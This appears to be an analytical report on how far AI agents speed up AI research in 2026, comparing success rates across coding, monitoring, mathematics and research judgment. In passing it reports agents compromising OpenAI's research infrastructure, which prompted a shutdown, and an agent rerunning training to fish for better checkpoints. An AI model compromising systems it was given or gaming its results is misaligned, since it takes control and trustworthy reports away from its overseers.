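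METR measured the finished models on clearly defined tasks, but the research behind those models included plenty of loosely defined work. The estimate doesn't divide the gain between the two kinds of research, so it doesn't show that AI speeds up clearly defined research more. The evidence that might do so isn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

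Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a figure for the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. This figure also can't show which kinds of work came first, because it is a single overall share. The Rundown AI reports that it was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. It counts work in which Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, weights tasks by human working time, and relies partly on Claude's ratings.

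### A forecast made in 2024

Forecasts made before the current agents existed are a useful check on explanations made afterwards. For Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, David Owen interviewed eight AI researchers in 2024 about which parts of their work AI would take over. They expected engineering, especially coding and debugging, to account for most of the automation over the following five years. They thought forming hypotheses and planning research would be harder to automate. They disagreed widely about how quickly automation would happen, with expectations for engineering ranging from modestly better assistants to nearly complete automation.

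Two years later, the predicted order looks right. Researchers at OpenAI delegate a lot of coding, debugging and monitoring to agents, but very little high-level planning. The most cautious interviewees already look wrong about speed, since agents now complete almost half of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

Two results fit the forecast less well. Agents fail at three quarters of serving code work, which is engineering, so "engineering" is too broad a category to predict from. In TasteVal, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than the experts did, at least when someone had supplied the problem and the score. The five properties fit these results a little better than the interviewees' division between engineering and ideas, because they allow for some engineering to suit AI badly and some experiment selection to suit it well.

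The forecast comes from only eight people, and it isn't independent of the five properties. Researchers who think coding is easy to automate probably think so because tests are quick to run and examples are plentiful. With this reasoning, they correctly predicted the broad order of the tasks before the results were measured.

### Success rates, time saved and value

OpenAI's breakdowns by task length and kind of work include only success rates, not the time people spend explaining, checking and repairing. That time probably differs a lot between kinds of work. A 79% success rate would be much less useful for interpreting results than for monitoring, because a wrong interpretation takes much longer to catch.

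Measures of activity don't fill this gap. By October, the average OpenAI researcher's agents were running for a combined 5.7 eight-hour days per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. Having agents write four data loaders in parallel shortens the wait, but the researcher still spends 4 × 165 = 660 minutes explaining, checking and redoing the work.

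Estimates of the work that agents replace can overstate the time saved. Epoch AI asked language models how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each change that 41 core contributors merged into OpenAI's public Codex code. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' days contained changes estimated to need more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. No one could have done that by hand, so AI must have changed what these engineers produce. But Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

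In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, each person produces roughly 1.67 times as much value with agents (1 ÷ 0.6). That is within the range of 1.4 to 2 from METR's survey of technical workers. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both figures depend on people imagining work without AI, and neither can be broken down by task.

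Trials could measure the speedup for each kind of task directly, but METR's own trials proved hard to run. Benchmarks avoid that difficulty, but METR notes that most tests of AI research report no human baseline, or none beyond 40 hours, and often use problems that differ from work at leading companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

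### How well each prediction holds

| Prediction | How it compares with the evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routine coding and debugging suit AI better than forming hypotheses and planning | Holds | Fairly strong, since it was also a forecast in 2024, though planning has no measured success rate |
| Less tidy tasks have lower success rates at the same length | Holds | Fairly strong for tasks of low to medium messiness, using old models |
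| Monitoring runs goes slightly better than writing serving code | The order holds, but the gap is far larger than predicted | Moderate, because the lengths of the tasks may differ |
| Cluster repairs and serving code go about equally well | Probably fails | Weak, because the evidence on repairs is mostly anecdotal |
| Designing experiments goes worse than coding | Fails when someone supplies the problem and the score, and otherwise seems to hold | Moderate |
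| Interpreting results and choosing directions go worst | Seems to hold | Weak, because it rests on small studies, researchers' opinions and what people choose to delegate |

The five properties are therefore fairly good at separating research tasks that suit AI from those that don't, but poor at predicting how large the difference will be. Someone choosing between two tasks in the middle of the table would learn more from giving an agent five examples of each than from the five properties.

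The evidence is weakest for the tasks that matter most to the argument, because people rarely delegate work that they expect an agent to get wrong. With the base example's numbers, a sensible researcher would not delegate a task if the agent's success rate was below about 19%. OpenAI's figures would then include few of the tasks that suit agents worst, and would overstate the success rate for every category.

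A company could correct this by randomly selecting some of the tasks researchers would normally keep for themselves, giving those to agents as well, and recording the human minutes spent on each. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence takes about 385 tasks of each kind, though a few dozen would be enough to detect a gap as wide as the one between monitoring and serving code.

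## Results the five properties do not explain

Monitoring training runs and writing serving code have almost equal ratings, but agents' success rates on them differ by 54 percentage points. AI's success in mathematics is even harder to explain. In autumn 2026, AI proved results that experts had failed to prove for decades, and some of the proofs needed new ideas, which agents rarely produce in ML research.

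### Why serving code fails so often

OpenAI's agents completed only 25% of serving tasks without help, even though serving code seems ideal for an agent because it can compare its new code with a version known to be correct.

One possible reason is that the systems are private. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* describes how the company develops its serving software together with its own chip, memory and network, and public code can't contain many examples of that. But OpenAI's research infrastructure is private too, and its researchers hear that agents are excellent at troubleshooting it. Troubleshooting may be easier, because it starts from an error message and a system that worked yesterday. OpenAI also uses other companies' chips, so it could compare how well agents do on those and on its own. If privacy is the main problem, agents should do much better on the other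 companies' chips.

Another possibility is that simple tests miss what happens when a system is busy. A serving system handles many requests at once, groups them into batches and reuses work when requests begin with the same text. If a timing bug spoils one request in 100,000, a test with 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing it, but a service that answers 10 million requests a day will hit it about 100 times.

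SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes a realistic load test that replays the request lengths, shared openings and timing of real Claude Code sessions, with the text removed. SemiAnalysis's partners have used it to guide more than 50 changes to serving software. But to run such a test, an agent needs recorded traffic and enough chips to replay it. Without both, its check is much weaker than the top rating for serving code implies.

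Reviewers may also have higher standards for code that serves customers than for other research code, and an agent counts as having needed help if its work is returned with a comment. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. If OpenAI's reviewers rejected half of the serving code that would be good enough elsewhere, a success rate of 46% would fall to 23%, close to the measured 25%. Higher standards alone could therefore explain the result, though this doesn't show that they do.

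Finally, good tests make failures easier to count. Suppose agents fail at half of the tasks in each of two categories. If tests expose every failure in one category but only half of the failures in the other, the measured success rates will be 50% and 75%. An AI classifier such as OpenAI's should count a server crash as a failure, but it may have no evidence that an agent overlooked a slow problem in a training run. Serving code could therefore look worse than work that is harder to check.

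Review standards and load seem to be more convincing explanations than privacy. In both cases the original rating was too generous because it was based only on whether the answers were correct.

### Why monitoring succeeds so often

Reading a loss curve is a standard example of tacit judgment, and in the study of 682 training runs, no monitor could reliably predict which runs would fail. OpenAI's agents still succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks.

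The two results may describe different work. Epoch AI's monitoring category, which OpenAI used in September, covers watching runs, catching problems as they emerge and restoring runs to a healthy state. An agent can do a lot of this by noticing that a job has stopped and restarting it, without having to predict a collapse.

Monitoring also gives an agent many chances to notice a problem. A 48-hour run produces its final score only at the end, but its logs arrive every few seconds or minutes. If an agent has a 30% chance of spotting a lasting problem each time it looks, ten independent looks give it a 97% chance. In practice the looks aren't independent, because an agent that misreads a curve once will probably misread it again. False alarms also add up. An agent that checks every five minutes for eight hours, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 62% chance of waking somebody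 unnecessarily at least once.

Records of past failures probably help less than one might expect. In the 682-run study, related runs helped the models predict loss curves more accurately but didn't make them reliable at predicting failure.

The simplest explanation is that most cases are easy. Suppose that out of 100 monitoring tasks, 80 involve a run that either finishes normally or crashes, and 20 involve an ambiguous curve. An agent that gets 76 of the easy cases and three of the hard ones right succeeds 79% of the time. If most runs are healthy, even a program that always reports "no problem" will score well.

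This would explain how agents can do well at OpenAI and badly in the 682-run study. OpenAI could test this explanation by reporting the share of real problems that agents caught, the number of false alarms, and the success rate on cases where experienced researchers disagreed. Until then, a researcher can reasonably let an agent watch for crashes overnight, but the 79% figure doesn't justify letting it decide whether an odd-looking run should continue.

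### What the mathematical results show

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, holds that waves can focus very strongly only for brief periods, so the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment than at the worst one. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that on October 18, 2026, OpenAI had an AI-generated proof for every dimension. The key step was to construct an auxiliary equation, which is a new idea by any ordinary standard.

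Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which set a limit on how quickly any algorithm could solve a large family of logic puzzles. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis was true, so expert consensus would have discouraged researchers from looking for a disproof.

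On the 0-to-2 scale used for ML tasks, proving a known conjecture might score 2 each for checking, feedback and context, 1 for coverage and 0 for judgment. The total of 7 is between the scores for writing a data loader and monitoring a run. That score doesn't predict failure, but it gives no reason to expect AI to succeed where specialists had failed for 35 years.

One interpretation is that easy checking outweighs everything else. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a computer can verify each one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a model able to translate ordinary proofs into this form can check its own work. In May 2026 Meta's attempt to do this for 26 textbooks was full of errors. By early September Anthropic had used a swarm of agents to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. OpenAI's results followed in October, and in November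 Anthropic could do the same formalisation in 30 hours. This timing is consistent with the interpretation.

Only about a third of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released on October 6 came with formal proofs. The local smoothing proof was translated into the proof-checking language Lean the day after OpenAI obtained it, so a formal check of the whole argument can't have guided the search, although checks of single steps or training on problems with known answers may have helped. Informal checking can also miss mistakes. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

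The NanoGPT speedrun is another reason to doubt that easy checking is enough. It has a clear score, and each run takes less than two minutes. METR examined four records from late 2025 and early 2026 that credited an AI agent alongside a person. All four were real improvements, such as better use of a chip's memory, but none was a deep idea. METR's analyst considers this weak evidence about agents' ideas because there were only four records, and the systems are older than those behind the October proofs.

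How much the need for new ideas slows work may depend on how long it takes to test a bad one. This may explain the results better than the view that the need for new ideas was never a barrier. Suppose one idea in 1,000 works. Trying all 1,000 takes 83 hours at five minutes each, but about five and a half years if each needs a 48-hour training run. Mathematicians and models don't choose ideas at random, so this is only a rough illustration of how the same inventiveness could produce a breakthrough in one field and very little in another.

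### How proofs differ from ML experiments

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent an ML method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, hadn't seen the paper describing it, had no internet access, and could each use 3,000 GPU-hours. Fable's method produced no improvement. Sol's produced 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it also made training much slower, and accounting for that reduced the figure to 15%.

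Newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still couldn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several bad results. This suggests that carrying out the idea was an obstacle as well as coming up with it, and an agent can easily abandon a good method because its first version doesn't work.

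The comparison with mathematics isn't a fair race. Owen and Bye tested one problem with public models, while OpenAI used internal ones. Nor is it clear how many conjectures OpenAI's models tried and failed to prove. METR warns that reports of AI contributions to difficult optimisation problems favour successes, and the same is probably true of mathematics. But the two kinds of work also differ in ways that should last longer than any one model:

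| | Mathematical proof | ML experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The argument is valid | The method helps enough to be worth using |
| Luck | Can't make a bad proof valid | Can make a useless method look good |
| Scope | Every case the theorem covers | The models, data and sizes in the test, and perhaps others |
| Partial work | A person or program can check one step alone | One component may show no benefit until the others work |
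| Problem | Often fixed for decades | Often still open when the work starts |

Luck played a large part in Owen and Bye's test, where Fable wrote that it was repeating training runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Repetition would not help with a proof checker, which would reject an invalid proof every time.

A formal check makes a difference even in theoretical work. Along with the two mathematical results, OpenAI announced a proof about the foundations of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. 杨 reports that Lean had verified the mathematical results, but experts including Nobel laureates in physics were still reviewing the quantum chromodynamics proof in late October.

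Progress in mathematics would be better evidence about ML research if training on problems with a clear answer also improved work on problems without one. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's developments, reports that after two years of attempts it was still unclear whether such training has this effect.

### Why the properties are hard to separate

Work that is easy to check often also gives quick feedback and needs little judgment, so it is hard to tell which property helped. In the illustrative ratings of eight ML tasks, the columns for checking, feedback and judgment correlate with one another at 0.82 to 0.91. Some of that correlation may come from the rater, since someone who thinks a task is good for AI will tend to rate it highly in every column.

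When two properties have a correlation of 0.9, separating their effects takes about five times as many tasks as it would if they were unrelated (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3). Only two of the eight tasks have a measured success rate, so infinitely many combinations of weights for the five properties would fit those two rates exactly.

Rating tasks after seeing the results makes this worse, because the ratings can be adjusted to fit any result, and an explanation that fits any result predicts nothing. A rater could lower serving code's mark for checking because load is hard to test, and raise monitoring's mark for feedback because logs arrive constantly. Both changes are reasonable, but they are suspect because they also bring the ratings closer to the results. Someone who knew about the October proofs could similarly raise mathematics from 7 to 10 by arguing that the literature covers the background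 and that a proof checker makes judgment unnecessary.

Difficulty is a serious rival explanation to the five properties. Liao and colleagues found that after about a third of requests, scientists followed up by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. They followed up more often when a request needed more expertise, even within the same kind of task, so the kind of task can't fully explain the follow-ups. But expertise overlaps with tacit judgment, and people may also ask more questions about hard problems because the answers interest them. Difficulty for people can't be the whole explanation either, because very few problems are harder for people than the local smoothing conjecture.

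The harm a mistake would cause may also matter, because people supervise work more closely when that harm is greater. This could explain why agents rarely finish model-serving code without help. But by the same reasoning, they should rarely monitor a large training run without help, because an unnoticed crash can waste a night of computing. The explanation fits both results only if most of the runs agents monitor are small.

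### A study that would test the explanations

A better study would start with a large set of real research tasks, including ones that people would normally do themselves. Before any agent tried them, several researchers would rate each task on the five properties, using written definitions, and give an outsider the ratings and a formula for combining them. They would also estimate how long each task takes by hand and how serious an error would be. Ideally, some raters would know ML well but seldom use agents, because anyone who uses agents every day already knows how they perform on many of these tasks.

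A second group would guess each success rate directly, without hearing about the five properties. If their guesses were as accurate as the formula's predictions, the properties might still help explain the results but would not improve the forecast.

The study would then change one property at a time. For the data loader, the versions could be:

| Version | Property | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
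| Half-day loader with tests and full instructions | None | Base example: 165 minutes of human time, speedup 1.45 |
| No tests and no known example count | Checking | v rises and p falls |
| Each test result arrives an hour late | Feedback | Elapsed time rises, and p falls if there is a deadline |
| Instructions omit the loader's purpose | Context | p falls, or s rises if the researcher has to explain |
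| Same library, but every function has a new name | Coverage | p falls, and documentation restores some of it |
| An expert's impression replaces the written standard | Judgment | s and v rise and p falls |

Each of these changes affects more than the property it is meant to vary. New function names slow people down too, so some people would have to do every version by hand to measure h again. Judgment is the hardest to vary on its own, because replacing a written standard with an expert's impression also makes the result harder to check. The study could partly correct for this by giving some agents a set of examples that the expert had already marked.

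The study would need about 93 tasks for each version, or 558 attempts across all six versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 30%. This is practical because agents can work in parallel. Detecting a smaller fall would take many more attempts.

Measuring speed takes much more human time, because METR's early-2025 trial showed that people's own estimates can't be trusted. Researchers would have to do randomly chosen tasks with and without AI, and record every minute they spent explaining, checking and repairing. If completion times typically vary by a factor of two, detecting a speedup of 1.5 in one version takes about 47 tasks in each condition. Six versions would take roughly 1,900 hours at the base example's times, or one person's working year. Showing that the speedup in one version is 1.5 times that in another would take about twice as many tasks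 per condition.

The explanation for mathematics needs a separate test, in which agents work on some puzzles that need an unusual idea and some that don't. For half of each kind they could submit as many answers as they liked, and for the other half only ten. If easy checking helps because agents lose little when an idea fails, the limit should lower the success rate far more on the puzzles that need an unusual idea. If it lowers the rate equally on both kinds, easy checking probably helps for some other reason, such as letting agents correct careless mistakes.

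## Which limits are temporary and which may last

A study like that would show what limited agents in the month researchers ran it. Someone planning a two-year project also has to guess which of those limits will remain at the end.

### A test for sorting obstacles

For any obstacle, a researcher can ask whether it would disappear with:

1. a better model, given the same files, tools and chips
2. better tools and records, given the same model
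3. more computing power
4. none of these

A team can run parts of this test instead of imagining the answers. It can give a new model last month's prompt or give the old model the records it lacked. In one such comparison, Wang and colleagues found that records of past experiments mattered more than the choice of model.

The answers below are judgments, and some are much safer than others.

| Obstacle | Better models | Better tools and records | More computing power | What may last |
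|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is hard to check | Help, by writing better tests | Help a lot where a test is possible | Helps when the problem is noise | Results that nobody can define in advance |
| Feedback is slow | Help a little, through fewer failed runs | Help a little, by stopping bad runs early | Shortens queues and some runs | Long runs that depend on each other |
| Context is missing | Help, by finding more of it | Remove most of it | Hardly helps | Choices that nobody has made yet |
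| Training data are thin | Help | Help, through documentation | Helps, through more practice | Very little |
| Judgment is tacit | Help, but perhaps slowly | Help if they include outcomes | Helps, by producing outcomes | Judgments whose outcomes arrive late or never |
| People keep the decision | No effect | No effect | No effect | All of it, for as long as people want |

An obstacle can be temporary in this sense and still last for years, since the test gives no dates.

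### Context and coverage

Better records would supply much of the context that models lack, even if models stopped improving, though better models could also reduce the need for records. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It points out that AI systems at the time could use only their training data and whatever someone supplied for the task, whereas a new employee learns a little about the codebase every day. An agent that did the same would need a long brief for its first data loader but only a short one by its tenth.

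Some context can't go into a record because it doesn't exist yet. If a team hasn't decided whether it cares more about accuracy or cost, the agent will have to guess or ask.

Thin coverage in the training data looks even easier to fix, at least for any one library. Documentation already helps a lot, and a company can train a model on its own code. But new methods and chips will keep appearing, so there will always be something the current model hasn't seen. This gap should matter less if models get better at learning from a manual.

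### Whether "hard to check" describes the task or the model

How easy a task is to check depends partly on who is attempting it. In August 2026, a researcher published a test in which 12 OpenAI models, from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each tried three times to reproduce the same experiment.

The experiment comes from a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei on using debate to make AI safer. The judge is a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. Two debaters take turns revealing pixels of an image, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They choose their moves by searching through ways the game could continue, much as a chess program does.

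The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed to reproduce the whole experiment, and most attempts from GPT-5 onwards succeeded. The ability therefore seems to appear suddenly when measured as pass or fail, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hardest parts. The reasoning model o1 built a real debate game in one of its three attempts. Programs by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but contained small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying debater cooperate with its opponent.

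Steady progress on each requirement of a task can look like sudden progress on the whole task. Suppose a model has the same independent chance of meeting each of 14 requirements. If that chance is 80%, the model meets all 14 only 4% of the time. At 95% the figure is 49%, and at 99% it is 87%.

The researcher also argues that in 2023 this task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because models' attempts were so far from correct that they would all have scored about the same. Once models could write partial versions, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones. A task that people call unverifiable may therefore be one that current models can't yet attempt well enough to grade.

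One task can show that this happens but not how often. This task also already had a correct answer, which an expert could turn into a checklist. An expert could probably write a similar checklist for interpreting a 0.4-point gain, with items such as "calculates the standard error" and "checks whether either group lost examples", but nobody knows how to write one for choosing next quarter's research direction. The 2018 paper was also public before OpenAI trained any of these models, so the later models' training data may include more discussion and code based on it.

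### Judgment and the supply of outcomes

In a spring 2026 article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives a reason to expect judgment to lag. He thinks models' taste is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. His tentative explanation is that taste comes mostly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and doesn't transfer well between fields. He guesses that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. But he also expected 2026 to be an unusually good year for pretraining, which he thought might shrink these weaknesses quickly.

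The later TasteVal results suggest that taste consists of several skills that improve at different rates. Models quickly got better at choosing experiments when a score came back within minutes, but their forecasts of results improved slowly. This fits the view that judgment improves fastest where there are many outcomes to learn from.

The largest decisions produce few outcomes to learn from. Suppose a company pursues 50 research directions a year and needs a year to tell whether each was worthwhile. It collects 50 outcomes a year, all about choices it made with older models and methods. By comparison, Prime Intellect's agents collected about 10,000 results in two weeks. The company also learns nothing about the directions it rejected unless it pursues some of them anyway. Cheap agents could make it affordable to pursue rejected directions that are small projects.

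Large experiments are also hard to use for training. Reinforcement learning repeats a task many times, so a company generally can't train a model on tasks that use as much computing power as the real work. Greenblatt thinks practice on tasks that use less computing power might transfer fairly well. If it does, scarce outcomes would be less of a barrier than one would expect from these numbers.

### Long runs, slow proof and decisions people keep

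More chips can shorten the training runs that limit how much AI assistance reduces elapsed time. But a company that doubles its chips can either finish the same run sooner or train a larger model in the same time, and if it keeps choosing the larger model, its runs will take as long as before. Greenblatt also expects growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years, as chip production or investors' willingness to pay reaches its limits.

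Testing a research direction takes even longer, because each experiment depends on the results of the last. Toner and colleagues describe this as a limit in many fields, where even the best experts need trial and error. Simulation can sometimes replace slow experiments, as it already does for many robotics tasks. The nearest equivalent in ML is the proxy experiment, whose results may not hold at scale. Better predictions would let a team skip more steps, but it would still have to run the large experiment to check those predictions.

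People may also keep control of decisions that an agent could make. The Rundown AI gives an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer may take a minute to answer. If a team instead approves changes at a weekly meeting, a finished data loader waits three and a half days on average, and a better model would not shorten that wait.

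Companies can stop much larger pieces of work. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry that September to slow the pace at which it improves its models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "a whole research lab in a data center" but still wants people to be in charge and set the goals.

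These limits depend on what people want, so it is hard to tell how long they will last. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even when the companies dislike the effects. A company could quickly drop a rule about human approval, or add one after the next incident. Anyone estimating a team's speedup should check its current rules and treat them as more likely to change than the length of a training run.

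### How the bottleneck moves

As AI takes over the easier tasks, the remaining ones take up a larger share of a researcher's time. Suppose a researcher spends four hours writing a data loader by hand and another four choosing the experiment and interpreting its result. If AI speeds up only the loader, choosing and interpreting will take up more than half of the total time.

| Loader | Minutes on the loader | Minutes choosing and interpreting | Speedup for the experiment | Share of time choosing and interpreting |
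|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 240 | 240 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Agent succeeds 50% of the time | 165 | 240 | 1.19 | 59% |
| Agent succeeds 95% of the time | 57 | 240 | 1.62 | 81% |
| No human time at all | 0 | 240 | 2.00 | 100% |

Once the agent succeeds 95% of the time, making it perfect would save only another 12 minutes. Speeding up choosing and interpreting by 10% would save 24 minutes, which is 5% of the total time before AI and 10% of the total in the last row. As coding improves, further progress on it therefore becomes less valuable and progress on judgment becomes more valuable.

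Amdahl's law says that the tasks AI doesn't speed up limit the overall speedup. It assumes that the list of tasks stays the same, but the list might change. A researcher who can get data loaders with almost no effort may run ten easy experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, so that extra experiments replace some of the judgment. In an extreme case, where AI could do easy-to-check work a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people, Greenblatt thinks AI research would speed up massively even with no improvement in other skills, probably through some method that nobody uses now.

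Daniel Paleka points out in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that AI companies know their own bottlenecks and can train models to deal with them. A company whose researchers spend 81% of their time choosing and interpreting has a strong reason to work on those tasks. The incentive alone doesn't provide the missing outcomes, but the company may pay to collect them.

So far the remaining tasks don't seem to have stopped the acceleration. Lorica reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would keep research from speeding up further over the next year. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration it had measured.

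### Forecasts of automated AI research

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines this as a system that advances research under human supervision, so people would still make some decisions if the company met its target. In September 2026 the company said it had already built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That description doesn't include a success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

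In spring 2026, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. More precisely, he gave about a 26% chance that the leading company could dismiss all its human researchers and slow down by only about 5%. He gave 30% to a weaker condition called parity, in which the company would lose less by dismissing those researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. His median date for parity was early 2031, and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's was early 2030.

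Greenblatt expects taste to improve slowly, but he puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at more than one in four, though he still considers it unlikely. This is partly because AI that helps with research also speeds up its own improvement. He also thinks that once an agent can reliably notice and fix its mistakes, it can keep working for almost any length of time, so each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. He saw signs of this earlier than he had expected on software tasks that are easy to check. He calls his guesses unstable, says they moved towards later dates within a single week, and thinks they mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down.

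In 2025, Paleka expected people and AI working together to shorten the research loop before full automation, without any new inventions in machine learning. An agent that follows vague instructions correctly, finds suspicious logic in code and learns what a particular researcher tends to want could save a lot of time without being able to do research alone. He concluded that AI's poor results at unaided research are no evidence of how much it speeds researchers up. That is too strong if it covers every case, since unaided success removes human time directly. But the data loader example supports his main point that an agent that usually fails alone can still give a good speedup when corrections are quick.

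The participants in the 2025 workshop disagreed about where all this leads, and Toner and colleagues sort their expectations into four accounts:

- AI automates more and more of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress explodes.
- AI automates more and more of it, but improvements become so hard to find that progress levels off anyway.
- Some tasks resist automation and hold everything else to their pace, as Amdahl's law predicts.
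- People keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI can't yet do, so they stay central even if progress is fast.

New data may not settle the argument over rapid AI progress, because both optimists and sceptics can explain away unwelcome results. In mid-2025, AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could attribute this to limited intelligence, and an optimist could attribute it to poor software tools. Rapid automation of coding is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that every other task will follow or only that the easy tasks were automated first.

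METR had access to inside information at Anthropic, but that didn't remove the problem. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

To help distinguish between these accounts, Toner and colleagues suggest watching how long AI takes to move from engineering to running experiments, then to ideas, and finally to strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy when they wrote. TasteVal now tests part of the work on ideas. The best model probably outperformed the experts on it, which is some evidence against the view that AI would stall after engineering. Strategy still has no comparable test, and one will be hard to build because its outcomes take a long time to appear.

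### Keeping an estimate current

OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 23 percentage points in seven months, or just over three points a month. At that pace, an agent that succeeded half the time three months ago would now succeed about 60% of the time, and the speedup on the data loader would have risen from 1.45 to 1.70. The true pace may be slower, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. Re-checking every three months and after any major model release seems reasonable for the numbers that depend on the model, but other numbers need a different schedule.

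- **Success on the team's own tasks, every three months.** Keep a fixed set of about twenty, including some that agents failed last time, and count the requirements met as well as the passes. Twenty tasks are too few to detect a ten-point change, but they will show when a kind of task goes from nearly always failing to usually succeeding.
- **Minutes spent explaining, checking and repairing, for one week every three months.** Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose time-tracking software for this, which avoids relying on memory. These minutes matter more as success rates rise. At a 95% success rate, explaining and checking take 45 of the loader's 57 minutes.
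- **Faults that turned up later, twice a year.** Chan and colleagues suggest looking back at work that AI produced and sorting the defects by how closely people had reviewed it. If lightly reviewed code turns out to be no worse, the team can shorten its checks.
- **Queues and run times, twice a year or when the team gets new chips.** The wait for a typical experiment determines how much of the saved human time will show up on the calendar.
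- **Actions that agents may take without approval, whenever a rule changes.** A written list makes this easy to check. A new model or a security incident is a good reason to read it again.
- **Research directions, once a year.** The team should compare what it expected with what happened, and note which directions it turned down. More frequent checks would mostly pick up noise.

Teams can use published data to check whether their experience is unusual. Anthropic proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Comparisons between two reports can mislead if the measurement method has changed.

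Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. He expected 90% success only on tasks of this kind that take people hours or days. Comparing both forecasts with test results from early 2027 would help readers decide how much weight to give his forecast for 2028.
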